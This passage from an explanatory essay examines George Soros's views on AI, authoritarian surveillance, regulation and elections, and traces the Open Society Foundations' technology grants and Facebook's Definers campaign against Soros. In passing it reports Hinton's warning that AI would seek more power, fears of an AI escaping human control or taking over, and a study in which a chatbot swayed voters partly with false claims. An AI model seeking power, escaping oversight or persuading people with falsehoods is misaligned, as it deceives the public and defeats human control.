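| The damage to China's economy could help cause a global depression | China's official growth fell to 3% in 2022, and the world economy kept growing |

Soros was right about the policy but misjudged the politics. His fourth and most interesting mistake was to think that Xi could not end zero-Covid because he could not admit he was wrong. Because Xi controlled the press, he was able to reverse the policy without doing so, and in February 2023 the party leadership declared a "decisive victory" over the virus.

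How China ended its zero-COVID policy is better evidence for Soros. The government lifted the restrictions at the start of winter, when only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 1.87 million more people than usual died in the following two months. The planning was disastrous, but it is hard to know from outside whether Xi was badly informed or chose badly.

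### The dictator's information problem

Political scientists had described this weakness long before Soros did. Ronald Wintrobe called it the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn what they really think of him, so the less he knows how secure he is.

AI might resolve this dilemma for a ruler. If he can learn what is happening directly from cameras and phone records, he has less need of honest subordinates. Yuval Noah Harari made a similar argument in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). He thought twentieth-century dictatorships were at a disadvantage because they tried to process too much information in one place, and that AI could make this centralization an advantage.

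Evidence from China's air pollution partly supports Harari. Local officials whose careers depended on clean air had an incentive to report low readings. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, by Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues (2022), found that reported particulate pollution rose by 35% almost immediately after the central government automated the monitoring stations, which suggests that officials had been underreporting it. The monitors were not AI, but they gave Beijing the kind of direct information that Harari had in mind.

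Opinions are hard to measure because people can hide them. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI can make a dictator's information worse. An algorithm trained on frightened people's posts learns what they think is safe to say. Its predictions look scientific and match what the ruler already believes, and the policies he bases on them produce more data of the same kind.

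China's rulers seem to understand some of this. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) compared posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before and after censorship. The censors left up much harsh criticism of the government and mostly removed posts that might bring people into the streets. This lets the government read complaints while making them less dangerous, although people still have reason to watch what they write.

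Soros's information argument therefore limits the asymmetry claim but doesn't refute it. AI could help a dictator stay in power while doing little to help him govern well. Xi's record since 2022 is consistent with that, as is evidence that police use of facial recognition reduces protest in China. But Soros expected bad information to threaten Xi's hold on power, and it hasn't so far.

The argument is harder to reconcile with his claim that AI-equipped dictatorships are a mortal threat to open societies, because regimes that keep blundering should be weaker competitors. But some of their blunders endanger everyone else. Soros considered the invasion of Ukraine a mistake of this kind and said it might have been the beginning of a third world war.

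### AI as the main source of the "polycrisis"

In March 2023 Soros still called climate change the world's biggest problem. In *Can Democracy Survive the Polycrisis?* (2023), published on 6 June, he ranked AI first among the causes of the "polycrisis", followed by climate change and the war in Ukraine. The historian Adam Tooze had popularised the word, which means several crises happening at once. Soros, then 92, handed control of OSF to his son Alex the same month, as Mollman (2023) noted in *George Soros says A.I. threatens democracies and helps authoritarians*.

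Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, seems to have changed Soros's mind. Hinton had left Google that spring to speak freely about AI's risks, and Soros wrote that his words made "a big impression on me". He quoted Hinton's estimate that AI would surpass human intelligence in five to twenty years, and his warning that it would soon realise that more power would help it achieve its goals.

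This reminded Soros of Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it. The master returns and breaks the spell. Soros saw no such master for AI, and wrote that neither he nor anyone else knew how to stop it.

Hinton feared that people would lose control of AI, whereas Soros, in his earlier speeches, had feared that rulers would use it to control people. If nobody can control AI, then Xi can't either, and it is a much less reliable tool for controlling people. Soros mentioned both fears without saying how they fit together. When he explained why AI "helps closed societies", he gave only his earlier reason, that it helps them watch their subjects.

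Soros also objected to AI on philosophical grounds. He has long held that people want to understand the world as observers and change it in their favour as participants, and that these aims interfere with each other. He wrote that recognising this helped him to distinguish right from wrong, and he looked to reality for moral guidance. He thought AI upset this scheme because it "has absolutely nothing to do with reality". In his view, AI creates its own reality, and people dismiss the results as hallucinations when they don't match the real world.

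This is partly right. A chatbot learns from text and has no experience of the events it describes, so it can produce a fluent falsehood as easily as a fact. But the text comes from people who were mostly describing the world, and some of the chatbot's answers can be checked regardless of its training data, because a faulty proof can be shown to fail and a faulty program can crash. In *WE MAY SURVIVE* (2025), Hinton looked back on 2025 and noted progress in mathematics and software engineering.

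The objection also undermines Soros's political argument. Surveillance is useful to a government only if it correctly identifies people and what they did, so a facial-recognition system with nothing to do with reality would be useless to the police. Soros seems to have been thinking of chatbots when he wrote about hallucination, and of cameras and databases when he wrote about control.

### Must regulation be global?

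Soros agreed with the experts who wanted to regulate AI, but he did not think it would work. His argument had four steps:

1. Anyone who evades AI regulations gains an unfair advantage over those who obey them.
2. So the regulations have to be enforceable everywhere.
3. Open and closed societies have radically different views on what to regulate and why.
4. So global regulations are "unattainable".

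The conclusion has held up so far, since there are still no globally enforceable rules on AI, but the reasoning behind it is less convincing.

The second step is true of only some dangers. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans certain kinds of social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by police. It protects people in Europe from these practices whether or not China bans them, and foreign companies have to comply if they want to sell there. One country's restraint helps much less if the danger is a system that escapes human control or a race to build better weapons.

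The third step overstates how far the two sides disagree. China and the EU have both adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content. China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023, five months after Soros's essay. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The declaration and the nuclear agreement are only statements of intent, but they concern some of the gravest risks.

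Open societies also disagree about AI. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it, but it lets governments exempt national security activities, which include many of the uses of AI that worried Soros most.

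Hostility between open and closed societies also does not rule out a treaty, as the Cold War showed. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where each could detect the other's tests. They also joined a ban on biological weapons in the 1970s, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a vast biological weapons programme. Soros was right to worry about cheating, but these cases suggest that being able to detect it matters more than sharing a system of government.

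Hinton is more hopeful than Soros about this. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2025, he said that countries would cooperate to stop AI from taking over, because none of them wants that, but not on cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, where their interests conflict. If he is right, the danger of an AI takeover, which most impressed Soros in 2023, may be the easiest for rival powers to regulate together.

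Soros had better reason to doubt that Congress would pass anything like an "AI Bill of Rights". Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. By September 2026 Washington was considering two designs for an AI regulator, both of which industry would run, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). These failures came from American politics and had little to do with the conflict between open and closed societies.

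### The 2024 elections

Soros thought AI's threat to elections needed urgent attention. The United States and probably Britain would vote in 2024, and he said AI would "undoubtedly play an important role" by spreading disinformation and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos.

Some people did try to influence elections with AI. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a fake Biden voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. But researchers found much less of this than Soros expected. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified only 16 AI-generated fakes that spread widely during Britain's election campaign, and found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result there or in the United States.

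Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases from elections around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. Some candidates, for instance, had used AI to translate their speeches. Most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI, by hiring an actor or mislabelling an old video. The researchers may have missed fakes shared in private messages.

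Soros may have worried about the wrong technique. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential race with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier studies had found for video advertisements. It did this mainly by offering facts and arguments, some of them false. The participants had agreed to the conversation, and a campaign would first have to persuade voters to have one. Still, no one has measured an effect this large for deepfakes.

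Soros appears to have published nothing on AI since the essay. The essay was still the most recent one listed on his website in July 2026, when he was 95.

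## The Open Society Foundations' technology funding

When Soros attacked Facebook and Google in January 2018, he chaired the Open Society Foundations (OSF), which had a budget of about $1 billion a year, so he could fund work on the problems he described. If the speech set OSF's technology priorities, grants on platform power should have appeared or grown after it, and strategy papers or staff accounts should link them to the speech. Programmes older than the speech would suggest that he took up a cause his foundations already supported. If the speeches and the grants were largely unrelated, the money would have gone to problems he seldom discussed.

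OSF was working on technology platforms well before Soros spoke about them at Davos. Its AI grants grew out of that work and mostly concern problems he hardly mentioned.

### Digital rights before the speech

In the 2000s OSF's Information Program mostly helped people get information. Web pages from 2008 and 2009 by the Open Society Institute, as the network was then called, describe free online access to scientific research, a study of copyright exceptions and a camp in India for digital activists. The programme also supported "watchdog groups" that responded to the repressive use of new communications technologies, according to fundsforNGOs' *Open Information Policy*. OSF's *2014 Expenditures* puts the programme's spending that year at $8.9 million.

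By 2015 OSF's concerns were close to those in Soros's later speeches. That February it joined four other American foundations in NetGain, a partnership on the future of the internet. OSF's *The Role of the Internet in Building Just and Open Societies*, which announced the partnership, warned of mass surveillance by governments and corporations, decisions by opaque algorithms, and new ways to manipulate public opinion. The partners later committed a combined $18 million to train and employ public-interest technologists, according to MacArthur Foundation's *NetGain*.

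In the same month, OSF and two other funders invited proposals from outside North America for research on algorithmic decisions. They divided $270,000 among 12 projects in 10 countries, according to Haven's *Preserving Open Society in a World Run by Algorithms*. In Poland, the Panoptykon Foundation set out to study how an algorithm sorted 1.8 million unemployed people into categories and allocated help to them. Fundación Vía Libre looked at how Buenos Aires assigned children to schools. Privacy International wanted to know what the City of London's free Wi-Fi collected about its users.

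A year later OSF was hiring a manager for a "Quantified Society" initiative. Grossman (2016), in the Information Program's newsletter *News digest*, described the initiative's subjects as discrimination based on data profiling and the manipulation of information on digital platforms. Soros made much the same complaint about manipulation at Davos in 2018.

The Open Society Foundations' *2018 Budget Overview* (2018) names "cyber-politics" as a priority for the whole network. The Information Program planned to document and counter the manipulation of online debate, which OSF had seen in the Brexit referendum, the vote on Colombia's peace agreement and the 2016 American election. The file is dated November 2018, but most of it was probably written before the speech, because it describes work in 2017 in the future tense.

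OSF budgeted $13.6 million for information and digital rights in 2018, compared with $63.3 million for migration. The information and digital rights budget was up 17% from $11.6 million, but programme spending as a whole rose by 19%, so the subject's share stayed small, at about 2%.

The share did not jump after the speech either. In a fact sheet on the 2018 budget, Open Society Foundations (2018) put journalism and information together at 6%, and a year later it put them at 5%. Technology spending could still have grown while journalism shrank, but there was no large shift of money towards Soros's new cause.

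Soros still chaired OSF's Global Board, which chose cyber-politics as a priority, so he may have pressed for it in private before he said anything at Davos. He may equally have learned about the subject from his staff, who had been writing about it since at least 2015.

### Facebook looks for a motive

Facebook's executives suspected that Soros had attacked the company for money. Within days of the speech, Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, emailed senior staff to ask why he had criticised the company and whether he stood to gain, according to WRAL's *Sheryl Sandberg Is Said to Have Asked Facebook Staff to Research George*, a New York Times report. She wanted to know whether he had shorted the stock by selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Facebook said its staff were already looking into his investments when she asked, according to BuzzFeed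 News' *Sheryl Sandberg Emailed Staff To Conduct Research On Billionaire George Soros*.

Public filings could not have shown whether Soros had bet against Facebook's stock, because large American investment managers had to report the shares they owned each quarter but not their short positions. His family office had recently held small stakes in Facebook and Google, which would have lost value if his speech had pushed the shares down. An investor can own shares and bet against them at the same time, so the stakes don't rule out a short position, but Facebook never produced evidence of one.

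Facebook also gave the job to Definers Public Affairs, a Republican-linked firm it had hired in 2017. In March 2018 a coalition called Freedom from Facebook began campaigning for regulators to break up the company. Definers gave journalists a two-page document that said at least four of the coalition's groups "receive funding or are aligned with George Soros", and that it was "very possible" he was funding the campaign. Ioanes found in *Here's how Facebook tried to tie George Soros to an anti-Facebook group* that the document did not support this.

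David Magerman, a philanthropist from the Philadelphia suburbs, founded the campaign, according to Vice's *Facebook is so afraid of this man it smeared him as both*. Ioanes cites a report that he was also its original funder. A coalition spokesman told BuzzFeed News that no money from Soros had funded the coalition's work, directly or indirectly.

Definers had better evidence about some of the coalition's members. Fortune (2018) quoted a tweet by Tim Miller of Definers saying that the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group in the coalition, had acknowledged receiving money from Soros. According to the Definers document, OSF had also funded the campaign groups MoveOn and SumOfUs. Gizmodo reported that Color of Change, a racial justice group that reporters often linked to the coalition, had received Soros money for unrelated work. But its president told Democracy Now! (2018) that the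 group had never belonged to the coalition.

OSF said it had supported a few of the groups but had made no grants for campaigns against Facebook. That can be true even though its money helped the campaigns, because a group with a grant for its running costs can spend more of its other money on campaigning. OSF had also budgeted $2 million in 2018 for work on "accountability in shaping online public discourse", one of its larger projects. Facebook was right to see OSF as a backer of its critics, but OSF listed this work in its own budget, and nothing in it was evidence of a secret campaign.

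### The protest and the board's reply

The New York Times revealed Definers' work on 14 November 2018. Patrick Gaspard, then OSF's president, wrote to Sandberg the same day, and Axios published his letter in *George Soros' foundations blast Facebook as threat to democracy* (2018). He said that attempts to demonise Soros had already led to death threats and a pipe bomb at his home, and that much of the false information about him spread on Facebook. "Your methods threaten the very values underpinning our democracy," he wrote.

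Facebook dismissed Definers, but its account of what had happened kept changing. Sandberg first said she had not known that Facebook had hired the firm. A week later she said she had received some of its work in briefing materials and a few emails, while Elliot Schrage, the departing head of communications, took responsibility for hiring it. Sandberg's email about Soros became public at the end of the month.

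On 4 December Gaspard complained to Facebook's board that Sandberg "did not speak in good faith" (Stampler, 2018, *Facebook's Board Wrote Soros' Foundation A Letter Fully Supporting Sheryl Sandberg*). The board replied the next day that Sandberg's question about shorting was "entirely appropriate given her role as COO". It said a company should make such checks when a well-known investor publicly attacks it (Chatterjee, 2018, *Facebook board backs Sandberg's request to initiate research into Soros*).

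That is a fair defence of the question, since Soros was famous for betting against the pound in 1992 and a speech by him could plausibly move a share price. But it does little to justify Definers telling reporters months later that he might be paying for a protest campaign.

Gaspard and others also accused Facebook of feeding an antisemitic conspiracy theory that Soros, who is Jewish, secretly funds protest movements around the world. In a letter published by Common Dreams (2018), MoveOn accused Definers of pushing "racist and antisemitic conspiracy theories". Sandberg, who is also Jewish, answered that it was "never anyone's intention to play into an anti-Semitic narrative" and called the idea abhorrent. Facebook said that Definers had only encouraged reporters to look into who funded the campaign, according to a CBS report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Miller said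 that the document was "entirely factual" and that he had defended Soros against smears.

Journalists have good reason to ask who funds a campaign, and nobody has shown that Definers invented the grants. But Definers also guessed in the document, without evidence, that Soros was behind the whole campaign, and that guess has the same form as the conspiracy theory. People who already believed the theory could take the guess as confirmation, whatever Facebook intended.

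### What kind of AI work OSF funds

OSF's later AI grants continued its work on algorithms and discrimination. In 2020 it was one of the foundations that backed the European AI Fund, which helps civil society groups influence AI policy in Europe. In 2021 it was an early funder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after she left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models.

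OSF's smaller grants include $200,000 for legal research in Britain in 2022 and 2023, to promote reforms to AI regulation and technical standards, according to DevelopmentAid (2025). Another DevelopmentAid (2025) entry lists $220,000 over two years for the group Data Rights, to hold companies and governments accountable for what they do online.

In November 2023 OSF and nine other funders joined an initiative that Vice-President Kamala Harris was promoting. Beasley (2023) reported in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* that they would invest at least $200 million. OSF's *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances* says instead that the ten foundations "collectively have $200 million invested in this field", which suggests that they had already committed much of the money. It does not give OSF's share.

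The funders wanted to protect democracy and rights from AI, use AI in the public interest, help workers shape its use, make AI companies more transparent, and support international rules. The largest known technology grant from the Open Society Foundations (OSF) since then went to Access Now, a digital rights organisation. OSF's *Awarded Grants* records $6 million for Access Now's general work over five years from 2024. According to an automated summary by Kindora, OSF also gave $2 million to Reset Tech for work on the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

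None of these grants pays for technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend and to detect when they don't. OSF's database has more than 20,000 entries, so it may contain an exception. Technical researchers use "interpretability" to mean the study of a model's inner workings, but the projects that the 2023 initiative described under that heading were mostly about holding companies accountable for bias and monopoly. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a different foundation with a similar name, is a leading funder of technical safety research.

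OSF therefore does little about the danger that struck Soros most in 2023, that people would lose control of AI. It also does less than one might expect about Chinese surveillance, the subject of his 2019 speech. This is partly because Russia banned OSF in 2015 and China put foreign charities under police supervision in 2017. Most of the grants concern what companies and elected governments do with AI, which Soros largely left out of his argument. The grants complement his speeches but would probably be much the same if he had never given them.

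### A billion dollars for universities

Soros committed far more money to education. At Davos in January 2020 he pledged $1 billion to the Open Society University Network, a group of institutions built around Bard College in New York State and Central European University (CEU), which he had founded in 1991. Hungary's government had recently forced CEU to move most of its teaching from Budapest to Vienna. Soros called the network the most important and enduring project of his life.

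The pledge was more than 70 times OSF's 2018 budget for information and digital rights. It also followed from his worry about "the freedom of mind", since universities that teach critical thinking are a sensible long-term answer to manipulation. They are less help against the instruments of control he had described a year earlier, because a government can use cameras to track independent thinkers as easily as anyone else.

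The member universities taught joint courses, many of them online, and offered places to refugees and at-risk scholars. Much of the money went to the two founding institutions. Kindora lists one-time awards of more than $30 million to Central European University and $37.5 million to Bard. In 2025 Bard and its partners continued much of the teaching under a new name, the Global Higher Education Alliance for the 21st Century, but the network did not become the permanent institution Soros had described.

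### Alex Soros and a smaller OSF

OSF's board elected Alex Soros as chairman in December 2022, six months before his father announced the handover. In the summer of 2023, OSF said it would cut at least 40% of its staff. It also told employees that it would end large parts of its work within the European Union and shift money elsewhere. This particularly threatened its technology work, since several of its long-standing grantees, including Panoptykon and the campaign network European Digital Rights, are based in the EU.

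Its giving fell sharply at first. The Foundation to Promote Open Society, one of the network's main grantmakers, gave $481.5 million in 2024, 36.6% less than the year before, according to Grantable's *Foundation to Promote Open Society*. The number of grants fell by 45%, to 738, while the average grant grew. Granted AI, a site for people seeking grants, puts the network's staff at about 500. OSF had more than 1,600 employees in 2018.

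These totals cover every subject, so technology funding may have fared better or worse than the rest. The five-year grant to Access Now suggests that OSF was concentrating its support on fewer groups, at least some of them in technology. But OSF was not among the ten American foundations that announced Humanity AI, a $500 million programme, in October 2025. Six of those foundations had been OSF's partners in the 2023 initiative.

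By then OSF was also under pressure from the American government. In August 2025 Donald Trump called for racketeering charges against George and Alex Soros, accusing them of supporting violent protests. The next month The New York Times reported that a senior Justice Department official had told federal prosecutors to draw up plans to investigate OSF. OSF denied the accusations and said its work was peaceful and lawful.

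Some of the pressure fell on the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies abuse and falsehoods on social media. OSF gave the group $250,000 in 2024, according to *George Soros Gave $250K to British Group Working To Censor Conservative News* in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative site that describes the group's work as censorship. The Western Journal, another conservative outlet, reported that the administration was weighing action related to both the group and the Soros network. In December 2025 the State Department tried to bar the group's British chief executive, Imran Ahmed, from the United States, where he lives, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. Such pressure can affect a foundation's grants even if it never loses a court case, because groups may hesitate to take its money.

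Under Alex Soros, OSF has sounded more hopeful about AI than his father did. George Soros wrote in June 2023 that he was instinctively opposed to it. Five months later Laleh Ispahani, who then ran OSF's work in the United States, said AI tools "could benefit people all over the world", depending on how people developed, used and oversaw them, and she thought there was still time to act.

George Soros and Ispahani both worried about deepfakes in politics, and both saw social media as an example of what happens when governments regulate too late. But Ispahani's other examples of danger were economic upheaval, lost jobs and risk scores that keep people in prison needlessly. She did not mention China or machines that escape human control. Her view is easier for a foundation to act on, because if nobody could enforce rules on AI, as Soros believed, there would be little point in paying for work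 on them.
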